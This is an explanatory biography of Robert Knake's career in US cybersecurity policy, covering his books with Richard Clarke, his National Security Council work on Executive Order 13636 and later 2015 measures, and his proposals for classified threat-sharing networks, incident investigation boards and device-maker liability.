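# Robert Knake's career in US cybersecurity policy

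## How did Robert Knake come to work on cybersecurity policy?

Robert K. Knake, who usually goes by Rob, is an American cybersecurity policy specialist. He finished college in 2001 and later that decade worked for the security consultancy of Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief. He then studied cyber war as a think-tank fellow. He served in the White House on the National Security Council staff from 2011 to 2015 and as a Deputy National Cyber Director from February 2022 into 2023. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rob Knake*, an undated staff biography, he is now an adjunct adviser at the institute and a principal at Orkestrel, a cybersecurity consultancy.

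The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that coordinates security policy across US agencies. A "director" there is a staff official, not its head. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is a US membership organisation and think tank on foreign policy. It takes no institutional positions, so Knake's publications there expressed his own views. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, finance and pipelines whose failure would seriously harm the public. Private companies own much of it in the United States, and in most of his jobs Knake has faced the question of what the government may ask of them.

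### From counterterrorism to cyber war

Knake earned a bachelor's degree in history and government from Connecticut College in 2001. He then worked as a research associate in national security studies at CFR before attending Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. These details come from the biographical note to *Counter-Terrorism Issues for the Next President*, an article he wrote with Clarke in February 2008. The note lists his Harvard degree as a master's in international security studies, while Segal's *Robert Knake Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*, a later CFR announcement, lists it as a master's in public policy. These are probably the same degree, and neither biography gives its year.

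He went from Harvard to Good Harbor Consulting. Clarke founded the firm in 2003 with two other officials who had just left government, John Tritak and Roger Cressey, as Fisher reported in *Cyber-Security Heavyweights to Sell Their Expertise* (2003). It offered advice on homeland security, cybersecurity, counterterrorism and infrastructure protection. Knake's biographies do not give the date he joined, but he was a director at the firm by February 2008 and later a principal. In 2006 he and Steven Simon, a CFR fellow, directed *The Forgotten Homeland*, a task force report for the Century Foundation, another think tank.

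The 2008 article appeared in the *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Clarke and Knake proposed withdrawing US troops from Iraq, giving the Director of National Intelligence control of all the intelligence agencies and their budgets, and breaking up the Department of Homeland Security. The emergency agency FEMA would become independent, a new agency would take over domestic intelligence, and the rest of the department would handle borders and transport. They discussed cyberspace only as part of intelligence, noting that the controls for vital systems were increasingly online and that people with the skills to operate in cyberspace were too scarce to spread across dozens of agencies.

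During the 2008 presidential campaign, Knake coordinated Barack Obama's Counter-Terrorism Task Force and sat on the Homeland Security Task Force. After the election he joined the transition team at the Department of Homeland Security, which he had just proposed dismantling, and wrote the review team's final report. These details come from a biography in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Must Take Stronger Leadership Role to Protect Interests at Risk*. A conference listing, InfoconDB's *Robert Knake*, uses nearly the same wording, so the two count as one source, and Knake probably supplied the text. Neither gives exact dates for the campaign or transition work.

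Knake's CFR International Affairs Fellowship began in about mid-2009. In July 2010 he told a House subcommittee that he had spent the past year at CFR studying conflict between states in cyberspace (House Committee on Science and Technology, *Planning for the Future of Cyber Attack Attribution*, 2010). His 2008 biography described a specialist in homeland security and critical infrastructure protection and did not mention cybersecurity. He seems to have turned to cybersecurity between that biography and the fellowship, probably through his interest in infrastructure, because protecting power grids involves protecting the computers that run them.

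### *Cyber War* and its critics

HarperCollins published Clarke and Knake's *Cyber War* in April 2010, during the fellowship. They mainly argued that cyberspace favours the attacker and that private companies cannot defend themselves against determined states. They revised that position in their second book, *The Fifth Domain*. *Cyber War* also argued that the US electric grid and banking system were open to attack from countries such as Iran, China and North Korea. It defined cyber war as a state's penetration of another nation's computers or networks to cause damage or disruption, which excludes ordinary crime and spying.

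Clarke explained the reasoning in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Richard Clarke on Cyber War*. An attacker can hide or take over computers inside the target country. Clarke said Russia's attack on Georgia came from a computer in Brooklyn. Victims may be unable to stop a theft even while watching it, as happened at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory that held government cybersecurity contracts. Yet under the government's plan, the Pentagon's new Cyber Command would protect the military, Homeland Security would protect the civilian agencies, and everybody else would have to protect themselves. Clarke compared this to telling U.S. Steel during the Cold War to buy its own air defences against Soviet bombers.

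*Cyber War* proposed a "Defensive Triad" in which the largest Internet providers would scan their networks for malicious software, power companies would separate the grid from the public Internet, and the Pentagon would harden its own systems. Clarke and Knake also wanted arms control treaties for cyberspace. It is uncertain how much of this was Knake's work. A New York Journal of Books reviewer noticed that his name was in much smaller type on the cover and guessed that he had written one chapter.

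Reviewers disagreed sharply about the threat. Fred Kaplan, in a Slate review that Physics Today excerpted in *Are we unprepared to fight a cyberwar?* (2010), thought the book might be the most important on national security policy in years. Singel (2010), in *Richard Clarke's Cyberwar*, a review for Wired, called the book's kind of rhetoric dangerous. He mainly criticized a scenario in which foreign hackers black out the country, crash trains, release chlorine gas and wipe bank records within fifteen minutes. He also disputed particular facts. The book blamed the 2003 Northeast blackout partly on a computer worm, although the Energy Department had concluded otherwise, and it blamed hackers for a power cut in Brazil, although the evidence pointed to sooty insulators. The book had no footnotes, so readers could not easily check such claims.

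In *Clarke and Knake's "Cyberwar"* (2010), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin called the book's doomsday scenarios overblown because so much has to go right for an attacker. His more damaging objections were to its proposals to scan Internet backbone traffic and disconnect the power grid from the Internet. Backbone links already ran at up to 40 gigabits per second, and the big providers exchanged traffic at far more points than the book allowed for, so scanning everything might be impossible. Scanners also miss attacks that nobody has seen before and cannot read encrypted traffic. Disconnecting the grid would not isolate it completely, since somebody still has to carry in software updates. Bellovin still recommended the book, which persuaded him that some form of arms control was probably feasible.

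Critics of the scenarios still supported regulation. Singel accepted that power companies, which face little competition, lack the incentive banks have to protect their networks, and he supported binding rules for them. The security technologist Bruce Schneier found "a lot of fear-mongering and hyperbole" and much unproven speculation, but in *Book Review* he agreed with most of the agenda, including regulation. His argument, which does not depend on whether anyone could black out the country in fifteen minutes, is that a secure grid is worth more to the country than to the company that owns it, so the market will not pay for enough security.

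In the radio interview, Clarke answered one of Singel's objections, that compulsory malware scanning would lead to filtering of unwelcome speech. He said that providers, not the government, would scan for attack software and ignore the content of messages, and that an outside privacy watchdog would check for abuse. He did not address the charge of exaggeration. Knake's own statements that summer were much calmer than the book. He told Congress that day-to-day cyber threats posed no danger to the existence of the United States.

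### Making states answerable

Knake spent part of the fellowship on a CFR report, *Internet Governance in an Age of Cyber Insecurity*, which CFR published later in 2010. At least six UN bodies were discussing how to govern the Internet, and the United States had largely stayed out of the talks. Knake argued that this left the field to Russia and China, which favoured an Internet under tight state control. As the Council on Foreign Relations summarised it, his plan had three parts:

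- international help for countries writing and enforcing cybercrime laws, with rewards and penalties to encourage them;
- norms of state behaviour that limit intrusion into civilian systems, in place of attempts to ban cyber weapons;
- a White House official to coordinate Internet policy, and a cyber bureau at the State Department.

He also wanted the United States to have experts work on the security flaws in the Internet's basic design, and to clean up its own networks before lecturing others.

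The second part of the plan faces a difficulty because a norm is worth little if nobody can tell who broke it. Knake addressed this problem on July 15, 2010, at a House Subcommittee on Technology and Innovation hearing on attribution, which means working out who carried out a cyber attack. In his written statement, *Untangling Attribution* (2010), he called the problem "largely overstated" for the gravest attacks.

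Knake began with deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could tell who had fired, and each had cities to lose. But many countries with strong hacking capabilities depend little on computer networks, so an American cyberattack in response would do them little harm even if Washington identified them correctly. Clarke had told his radio audience that deterrence was shaky partly because the attacker's identity is not always clear, but Knake thought this unequal dependence on networks might be the bigger obstacle.

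Next he separated attacks by how they arrive. If someone uses a thumb drive, a radio signal or a tampered component, investigators can do ordinary detective work on who had the motive and the opportunity. Attacks over the Internet are harder, but not all to the same degree:

| Attack over the Internet | Can the victim identify the attacker? | What Knake thought was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber warfare | Almost always, to some level | Agreement on how much certainty the president needs, and on the response |
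| Espionage | Usually well enough | Norms that limit spying |
| Flooding a target with traffic | Hard, because senders can fake their address | A more secure Internet protocol, or quick shutdown of infected machines |
| Crime | Often to a machine; a prosecution needs a person | Cross-border legal cooperation and investigators |
| Nuisance, such as spam | Rarely a problem | Enforcement |

The case for the first row rests on the small number of possible culprits. A catastrophic attack takes money, time and skilled teams. Knake cited estimates, without naming a source, that as few as four countries could manage one, and at most about 100 states and groups close to them. Intelligence on their capabilities and intentions would shorten the list further. His example for espionage was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who passed several hundred pages to Moscow over two decades and went to prison for life.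 According to press accounts, foreign services had since taken terabytes from US government systems, at almost no risk to the people doing it. Knake argued that better proof of their identity would not change that, because Washington had no settled response.

Investigators can nearly always trace an attack back at least one step, to a machine in some country. Knake's main proposal was that the United States should ask that country for help. If the country cooperated, the matter would stay with the police, but if it refused, Washington should treat the refusal as culpability and the incident as a hostile attack. The precedent was a 1999 warning to the Taliban from Michael Sheehan, the US ambassador for counterterrorism, that the United States would hold them responsible for al-Qaeda's attacks. Knake would fault a state for failing to respond, but not merely because someone had used its territory.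 He did not want governments watching their citizens closely enough to prevent every attack.

The first step in the trace is the weak point. In written testimony, Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group, cited research showing that skilled hackers deliberately route attacks through countries on bad terms with the victim's government. Such a country might refuse to help for its own reasons, and Knake's rule would then hold it responsible for someone else's attack. Another witness, David Wheeler of the Institute for Defense Analyses, warned that some attackers' only goal may be to get someone else blamed.

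Rotenberg had come mainly to argue about privacy, but on the largest question he and Knake both opposed a proposal from some security specialists that every packet of Internet data carry a "license plate" identifying its sender. Knake told the subcommittee that criminals would get around such a system while ordinary users lost nearly all their privacy, and that authoritarian governments would gain the most. Rotenberg supported the last point with examples from China and Burma, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology record. Chinese users had to register with the police, and Internet cafes there kept logs of their activity for up to 60 days. Cafes in Burma had to capture customers' screens every five minutes. In the United States, he argued, a compulsory Internet ID would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects anonymous speech. His staff had found that courts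 would uphold an online identification rule only for convicted sex offenders, and only under tight limits. He added that a store of everyone's identities would attract hackers.

Knake and Rotenberg disagreed about services such as Tor, which hide a user's identity. Knake wanted these services to limit users to web browsing and to keep logs that police could obtain in criminal cases. Rotenberg replied that a service able to identify a distributor of child abuse images can also identify a human rights advocate. The subcommittee's chairman, David Wu, asked what a service should do when a repressive state's court order looks as valid as an American one. "That is the dilemma," Rotenberg said. Knake answered that people need anonymity for only a few purposes, such as free speech and access to information, so barring transactions would cut a lot of crime. But this would not help dissidents, who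 need anonymity for those purposes and whose names would still be in the logs.

Knake was more willing than Rotenberg to have the government change the Internet's technical rules. He wanted protocols that stop senders from faking their network or email addresses, and he had lost patience with the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes such standards by consensus. Researchers had found security flaws in the Internet's address system in 1990, but operators were only starting to install the fix in 2010. In answers after the hearing, he wrote that the government should set the goals, fund the work and require adoption. More than thirty partnerships already existed for government and companies to share information on cyber threats, and he thought the theory behind them, that better-informed companies would protect themselves, had proved wrong.

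Within months, Knake was a senior counselor at the Department of Homeland Security. He held that job for a year before he joined the NSC staff in 2011, according to The Record's *White House cyber official Rob Knake to depart*. His CFR and Institute for Security and Technology biographies omit the post, and The Record gives no start date. He was still testifying as a CFR fellow in mid-July 2010, so he could have spent a full year at the department only if he joined the NSC staff in the second half of 2011.

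## What did Knake do at the National Security Council from 2011 to 2015?

Knake's title was Director for Cybersecurity Policy. An NSC director drafts policy for the president, gets the agencies to agree on it, and runs the process they use to carry it out.

Knake was the contact for questions about a draft executive order on infrastructure security, which the White House (2012) sent to 28 officials with a memorandum dated September 28, 2012. The recipients included Keith Alexander, head of the National Security Agency, and Antony Blinken in the vice president's office. Their agencies had a week to comment and agree. They replied in writing because this was a "paper" meeting of the Deputies Committee, a group of senior officials just below the agency heads.

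Several officials ranked between Knake and the president. One was the Senior Director for Cybersecurity, a post Ari Schwartz held for part of the Obama years, according to The Cipher Brief. Michael Daniel, a former budget official, took charge of cybersecurity policy across the agencies in 2012, as Federal Times (2014) reported. Above Daniel was the president's assistant for homeland security and counterterrorism, first John Brennan and then Lisa Monaco. When Knake returned to Clarke's firm, Good Harbor, in February 2015, the firm announced the hiring of the "WH Cybersecurity Director" (Good Harbor, 2015), which sounds more like Daniel's job than Knake's.

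### Executive Order 13636

In May 2011 the administration sent Congress a proposed law that would have let the Department of Homeland Security regulate all critical infrastructure, except where adequate rules already existed. Owners would have had to write cybersecurity plans, and the department would have checked how well they carried them out. In 2012 the White House backed a Senate bill from a group including Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins, but it failed in a Senate vote, according to Wiggin and Dana's *White House Issues Cybersecurity Executive Order*.

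*Cybersecurity Executive Order* (Rosenzweig, 2012), published on September 17, includes a letter from Brennan telling Senator Rockefeller that the weak security of critical infrastructure required "new and updated laws". The staff circulated its draft order eleven days later. A president cannot create regulatory powers by executive order, so the draft relied on existing regulators. According to the discussion paper sent with the draft, this meant the order might not reach every sector. The order also could not protect participating companies from lawsuits, as the Senate bill would have done.

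Obama signed *Executive Order 13636* on February 12, 2013, and announced it in his State of the Union address. It directed the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to lead work on a "Cybersecurity Framework", a set of standards and procedures for managing cyber risk. NIST had to use existing industry standards as far as possible, take public comments and avoid favouring particular technologies. Homeland Security would run a voluntary programme to encourage companies to adopt the framework. NIST released it in 2014, and the Energy Department then worked with energy companies on guidance for fitting their existing security programmes to it, according to the department's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity (EO 13636)*.

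Section 4 of the order required the government to write an unclassified report whenever it learned of a cyber threat to a specific American target, and to get the report to the target quickly. The order also opened a programme called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services to every infrastructure sector. Under the programme, the government gives classified threat data to security providers, which use it to block attacks on their customers. In *Preparing for the Future*, his written testimony to a House subcommittee, Knake (2019) credited the agencies with starting to notify companies in 2013 and said such warnings had become one of the main ways companies learn of incidents. He thought the blocking service was useful but insufficient, because a company also needs to know who is attacking it, why, and what the attacker may do next.

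Section 9 gave Homeland Security 150 days to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have "catastrophic regional or national effects". The department would notify the owners confidentially, and they could ask it to reconsider. The section itself imposed no security requirements on them. Staff at the listed companies got priority for security clearances, and regulators had to consider the list when judging whether their own rules were strong enough. Knake later proposed a classified communications network for these companies.

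The text changed considerably between the draft that Knake handled and the version that Obama signed:

| Subject | Draft, September 2012 | Signed order, February 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the list | A "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health | "Catastrophic" regional or national effects |
| Exemptions from the list | None | Commercial information technology products and consumer services |
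| If existing rules are too weak | Encourages regulators to propose new ones | Requires regulators to propose "actions" |
| Deadline for a preliminary framework | 180 days | 240 days |
| Incident reports from companies | Homeland Security would request them | No such request in the information-sharing section |

These changes matter for the claim that Knake wrote the order. The claim comes from Nextgov's *Federal 100* (2013), a one-paragraph award profile published the month after the signing. This seems to be the Federal Computer Week piece that CFR's biography cites for the "Cyber Wizard" label. The profile called Knake the order's author and reported that unnamed colleagues admired his knowledge of the Homeland Security Act and his diplomacy with agencies and companies. Award profiles are meant to flatter, so this one would be thin evidence by itself, but the 2012 memorandum independently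 puts Knake at the centre of the drafting. He was probably the main drafter on the staff, working under Daniel and revising the text as agencies objected. NIST, with the companies it consulted, deserves the credit for the framework itself.

### The argument over voluntary standards

The main objection to voluntary standards is that companies can ignore them, and Schneier's point about the power grid suggests that many would. Knake had doubted in 2010 that informing companies was enough, yet the order he then worked on relied heavily on informing them and hoping they would act. Marshall (2013) reported in *Cybercom Commander Calls Cybersecurity Order First Step* that Alexander, who presented the order alongside officials from the White House, Commerce and Homeland Security, called it a step toward protecting infrastructure.

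Others opposed the president acting at all. Before the draft leaked to the press, Republican senators attacked the planned order in an op-ed and argued for the House's approach, according to The Next Web.

The best defence of the order is that Obama had no legal power to require more. The order also combined voluntary cooperation with the use of existing federal powers, as the Congressional Research Service noted. A regulator that already had authority over an industry's cybersecurity could turn parts of the framework into binding rules, but companies in a sector without such a regulator could still ignore it.

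Knake later defended partnership on other grounds. In his 2019 testimony he opposed making companies disclose breaches to a federal investigator, because he thought compulsion would make the relationship adversarial and damage cooperation. This argument is stronger for breaches than for security standards. A company can hide a breach, at least for a while, so investigators need its goodwill. An inspector can check whether a power company has installed the required protections even if the company resents the visit.

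### Two measures issued after Knake left

According to Segal, Knake also "worked to establish" the policies behind two February 2015 measures, an order on information-sharing groups and a new intelligence centre. Both became public just after he left. Good Harbor wrote on February 12 that he had served "until last week". Monaco announced the centre on February 10, according to Akin Gump's *Obama Administration Announces Creation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center* (2015), and Obama signed the order on February 13.

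Given the timing, Knake could have played a large role in the 2015 measures. The draft infrastructure order circulated more than four months before it was signed, so staff had probably been working on the measures well before he left. But the claim that he played a large role rests on biographies, and the official texts do not name the drafters. A C4ISRNET speaker biography repeats Segal's wording almost exactly, so it is not independent support.

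The White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) directed Homeland Security to encourage companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations, groups whose members exchange data on cyber threats. Similar groups already existed for particular industries, but the new ones could also form around a region or a shared threat, and could operate for profit. A nongovernmental body, chosen by open competition, would write voluntary standards for their contracts, technical methods and privacy protections. The order also let Homeland Security's cyber operations centre sign agreements with the groups, and changed the rules on classified information so that their members could receive some of it.

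The other measure created the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center under the Director of National Intelligence. Several agencies already had cyber centres, but policymakers lacked a combined picture of foreign threats and who was behind them. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), the new centre would have about 50 staff drawn from other agencies and would apply lessons from counterterrorism, the field in which Knake had started. It would not collect intelligence, run investigations or deal directly with companies. But the White House's *Memorandum on Establishment of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center* (2015) required it to make sure that agencies lowered the classification of threat data as far as possible, so that the data could reach companies through the 2013 order's reporting system.

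Neither measure could legally protect companies that shared data. In its *FACT SHEET* on Order 13691, the White House presented the order as preparation for a law that would, and Congress passed such a law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, later in 2015. The act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another, but it does not reward them for adopting the NIST framework.

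In 2019 Knake told Congress that his "productive bipartisan working relationship" with its members had led to several laws, and he gave this one as his example. He had left months before it passed. He may well have worked on the proposal that the administration sent to Congress in January 2015, but he did not say in his testimony what he contributed.

### Incident response and software flaws

CFR's biography also says Knake "built and managed" the federal processes for responding to cyber incidents and managing vulnerabilities. Public documents only partly support this. When the Biden White House appointed him in 2022, it confirmed that he had worked in the NSC's cyber directorate but did not describe his duties there. The fact sheet on the intelligence centre mentions an interagency Cyber Response Group, in which the White House expected the centre to play a critical part. This may be the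 incident-response process in the biography, but the fact sheet does not identify who created or ran the group.

"Vulnerability management" probably refers, at least in part, to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which agencies use to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw it does not know about. If they tell the maker, it can fix the flaw and protect the product's users. Intelligence agencies can use a flaw that is kept secret to break into foreign systems, but criminals or other governments may find it too.

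According to Mozilla, the government set up this process in 2010 but did not put it into operation until Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that became public in April 2014. Knake joined the staff in 2011, so he did not create the process, but he was there when it began operating and could have helped rebuild it.

After leaving government, Schwartz and Knake (2016), in *Government's Role in Vulnerability Disclosure*, called for a permanent vulnerability disclosure process with clear oversight. They thought the White House could publish information such as how long agencies keep flaws before disclosing them, without exposing how it found them. They argued that the secrecy had caused an "unnecessary lack of public confidence", as FCW's *Ex-White House officials call for reform of zero-day disclosures* (2016) reported.

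### The policies in 2026

The NIST framework has lasted. Donald Trump's 2017 cybersecurity order built on Obama's, as Steptoe's *Executive Order Addresses Federal Network and Infrastructure Cybersecurity Issues* noted, and NIST published a second major version of the framework in 2024.

The intelligence centre lasted about ten years. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would dissolve it and move its functions elsewhere in her office (ODNI), according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. ODNI argued that staff at the National Intelligence Council already did similar monitoring. Current and former officials disagreed, telling Defense One (2025) that the centre was critical for sharing cyber information within the US government and with other governments. The overlap in monitoring does not settle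 whether another office can replace the centre's work on sharing.

The 2015 law expired in September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and revived it for short periods. The latest extension runs until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will not support a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies over users' speech. In November, 35 business groups urged Congress to adopt the House version, arguing that defenders have less time to warn one another now that AI systems find and exploit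 software flaws so quickly.

The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Daniel, who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the law's status may have put off new participants. He wants Congress to renew the law for a medium term and use the time to update its definitions for AI. For example, he wants them to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

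## What did Knake propose between the two White House posts?

Knake held several overlapping roles in the seven years between his White House jobs. Good Harbor announced on February 12, 2015 that he had returned as a senior adviser, and he was already an adjunct professor at Georgetown University. He then joined CFR's programme on digital and cyberspace policy, although Segal's announcement is undated. According to his ExpertFile profile, he was a senior fellow there by December 2016, when NPR interviewed him. In November 2017 he told Congress that he had "recently joined" Northeastern University's Global Resilience Institute as well, and he still held both posts in October 2019. Paladin Capital Group, a later employer, lists a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center without dates. In November 2021 the center published a report he co-wrote.

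Knake advised companies throughout this period, including startups and investment firms, according to Penguin Random House's author biography, *Robert K. Knake*. ExpertFile lists him as a principal at Orkestrel, a senior adviser to Versive and a member of the federal advisory board of Cylance, which made antivirus software.

Knake made his main proposals in testimony to the same House subcommittee in 2017 and 2019. CFR's file of the 2019 testimony has the right title on its cover but contains the 2017 text, addressed to a chairman who had since been replaced. His praise for government warnings to hacked companies, his opposition to compulsory disclosure and his remark about bipartisan work with Congress therefore come from the 2017 testimony. Inside Cybersecurity's *Council on Foreign Relations testimony at House Homeland Security hearing* dates that testimony to November 15, 2016, which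 must be wrong because Knake discussed a June 2017 paper in it. The official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Maximizing the Value of Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2018), gives the date as November 15, 2017.

### The revised view of defence

In *The Fifth Domain* (Penguin, 2019), Clarke and Knake dropped their claim that companies could not defend themselves against determined states. Knake explained why to the subcommittee on October 22 that year. He thought *Cyber War* had been right about North Korea's rise as a hacking power and about Chinese economic espionage, but had missed Russian interference in elections. The "greatest error", he said, was failing to see the technology trends that would let defenders manage even the most determined state attackers.

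In 2011 researchers at Lockheed Martin published a paper on what they called the "kill chain", the series of steps an intruder must complete. These are to study the target, build and deliver something that can break into it, take over a first machine, gain administrator rights, move through the network, and steal or destroy what they came for. The defender needs to catch the intruder at only one of these steps. The older reasoning was that an attacker needs to find only one vulnerable computer, while the defender has to protect all of them. Clarke and Knake called the paper the greatest advance in cybersecurity of the decade.

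Suppose, for example, that a defender has only a 30% chance of noticing an intruder at each of seven steps. If the chances are independent, the intruder gets through all seven unnoticed about 8% of the time (0.7 to the seventh power), and the defender catches the other 92% or so. Real chances are not independent, since an intruder who switches off the monitoring software can escape notice at several steps at once, but a series of mediocre checks can still be very effective.

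Knake also credited new products, including software that watches each computer for unusual behaviour and cloud systems that can create a computing environment for one task and delete it soon afterwards, along with any foothold an intruder has gained there. But he thought that only a "small handful" of companies used these methods fully, and that school districts, local governments and small businesses did not.

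He offered little evidence that the best companies were coping. He cited no figures on breaches, and at the same hearing he said that nobody had a clear picture of how badly foreign hackers had penetrated American companies, because the companies avoid disclosing it. If companies hide their breaches, outsiders can't easily tell which ones are keeping attackers out. He also accepted an estimate that Chinese economic espionage had cost as much as $400 billion.

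Another witness, the cybersecurity investor Niloofar Razi Howe, still held something close to the *Cyber War* view. She thought it unfair to expect companies to defend themselves against committed states, and said that even the strongest defenses eventually fail if nothing deters the attacker. Knake agreed that the United States should confront attackers where it could, but he doubted that it could do much to them. He preferred to focus on resilience, which meant making most attacks fail and recovering quickly from the rest.

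### A secure network for threat information

The government often knows what would help a company spot an intruder, but cannot share it because the information is classified. *FINnet* (2017), a paper from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a trade association, proposed a classified network for sharing such information with banks. ExecutiveBiz named Knake as one of the main authors and reported that the first trial would include up to eight banks. The proposed network was modelled on DIBnet, which the Pentagon uses to share threat information with defence contractors. A post on the Council on Foreign Relations website the next month compared fast sharing to herd immunity, because hackers could no longer reuse the same tools and machines against one company after another.

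By November 2017 Knake had widened the idea into "CInet", a network for critical infrastructure that would begin with the Section 9 companies, where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. Officials already gave classified briefings to some company staff, but he thought these were little use for day-to-day defence. A company could use CInet to ask the agencies about an attack that the government's blocking service had stopped, and to discuss it with other targets.

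He also wanted CInet to carry the signals that control power systems and other infrastructure, keeping those signals off the public Internet, and to let companies coordinate repairs if the Internet failed. Homeland Security had run a backup network for such repairs, but cancelled it in 2013. Knake thought nobody had used it because it carried only unclassified information, which people could just as easily email. Staff would have to use CInet every day to get classified information, so they would know how to use it in an emergency.

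Knake's 2017 design allowed for Bellovin's point that an isolated grid still needs software updates. Data would enter and leave through "guards", systems that governments use to move files safely between classified and unclassified networks. The operators would also monitor traffic inside the network for anyone who got past the guards. The Global Resilience Institute later worked with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on a separate network for the electric grid.

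In written questions after the 2017 hearing, Representative James Langevin asked how secret information could protect a bank's ordinary computers. Banks did most of their business on unclassified systems, and lacked cleared staff and secure rooms. Knake answered that defence contractors already used classified information in this way. Agencies would either declassify the technical signs of an attack or feed them into the blocking service, and CInet would supply the explanation. A bank would need a secure room with a laptop and a phone, and could start by borrowing one from the government or a contractor. He noted that five of the eight largest globally important US banks had security chiefs with national security backgrounds.

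This was a good answer for the biggest banks, but other testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security suggests a new network would not have removed the main obstacle. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association, said cleared staff sometimes received warnings they could not pass to the uncleared colleagues who had to act on them. Ann Barron-DiCamillo of American Express said her company could not get clearances for more staff if it signed the agreement for Homeland Security's sharing programmes.

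By 2019 Knake had a cheaper design that partly dealt with this. Northeastern and the Advanced Cybersecurity Center had built a prototype with foundation funding, and each secure terminal would cost about $300 a year. Only named users could open one, and the design blocked common attacks such as phishing emails. He proposed running the network at the Confidential level, one below Secret, and creating a faster and cheaper clearance for it.

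The $300 does not include the cost of clearances or of preparing the intelligence. One official had already asked people on Knake's side of the argument, "is the juice worth the squeeze?" Knake replied in 2017 that the government owed companies the information they needed to protect themselves, and suggested that the government pay for a trial and charge users later. In 2019 he admitted that the "hard part" would be persuading intelligence agencies to collect information for companies and lower its classification.

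### A board to investigate cyber incidents

In 2016, Knake proposed a federally sponsored cyber insurance programme. Companies that joined would have to allow full investigations of their incidents, according to the Jackson School of International Studies' *The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity*. The proposal built on the idea of a "cyber NTSB", which cybersecurity specialists had been suggesting since 1991. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes to find the cause, not to assign blame, and airlines use its findings to prevent further crashes.

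In 2017, Knake proposed that companies agree in advance to have any breaches investigated, in return for cheaper insurance. Investigators would then share the lessons without naming the company. He wanted the commitment made in advance because a hacked company, unlike an airline after a crash, can often keep the matter quiet, and explaining what went wrong helps only other companies. He thought insurers might set this up without federal help, because investigating one client's breach could reveal related break-ins at others.

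Langevin asked why a company would accept the risk to its reputation. Knake suggested that Congress guarantee anonymity and keep the investigators' information from regulators, although companies would still have to make any disclosures the law already required. This would reassure some companies, but those with the most embarrassing security would have the strongest reason to turn down the discount.

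In 2019 Knake put more emphasis on publicity, and wanted companies to disclose many more incidents, partly so that investors could punish poor security. This conflicts with anonymity, because investors cannot punish a company if they do not know its name. Representative Van Taylor objected that disclosing an attack shows other attackers where to strike. Knake replied that the attacker already knows about the flaw and that the victim would have fixed it by then. Other companies might not have fixed it, so he also suggested telling only trusted companies and agencies, but that would again leave investors uninformed.

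Knake and Adam Shostack, a security specialist, planned a workshop on the idea for early 2020, but the pandemic delayed it. According to Shostack's *Lesson-learning workstream*, more than 70 experts took part online over four months in 2021. The Belfer Center organised it with Northeastern's support, and the National Science Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation paid for it. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) reported the results that November, after President Biden had ordered the creation of a Cyber Safety Review Board. Among other problems, the report examined how a board would find out about incidents, since most leave nothing like a crash site. Not all the participants agreed with the findings, which were the three writers' own.

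### Liability for device makers

Knake argued in 2019 that the government should "require outcomes" instead of listing security measures, because attackers would work around any list. He also observed that finance and defence, the industries that managed cyber risk best, were both regulated. That is weak evidence for regulation, since banks and defence contractors also have large security budgets and attract skilled attackers.

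Knake was especially worried about Internet-connected devices, from home gadgets to industrial controls. Manufacturers wrote poor code and made updates difficult, and owners often forgot about devices after installing them. Faster 5G mobile networks would connect many more of these devices directly to the Internet. He supported the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act, a bill that would set standards for devices the government buys. He expected manufacturers to sell the same safer products to everyone else, because making two versions costs more.

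He also wanted manufacturers to be liable for harm a device causes throughout its working life. A manufacturer that has to pay for the damage from a hack has a reason to write better code and keep issuing updates after the sale. Knake acknowledged that this would be a "radical departure" for information technology, but thought it necessary now that people's lives depended on some of these devices.

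Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, worried that Congress might overreact and stifle innovation. Knake's answer covered disclosure, the investigation board and the classified network, but not that concern. His point about outcomes partly addresses it, because a manufacturer free to choose its own security measures can keep experimenting. But he did not explain how a court should divide the blame among a manufacturer, the supplier of a faulty component and an owner who ignored the updates. A small manufacturer that could not predict its share might decide not to make the device.

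### Treating data spills like oil spills

Knake developed the insurance proposal with Stephen Flynn, a retired Coast Guard officer who directed the Global Resilience Institute. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Congress passed a law that requires operators of ships entering US waters to prove that they or their insurers can pay to clean up a spill. Flynn and Knake wanted similar rules for personal data. Congress would set a sum for each lost record, and anyone holding records would need enough insurance to cover losing all of them.

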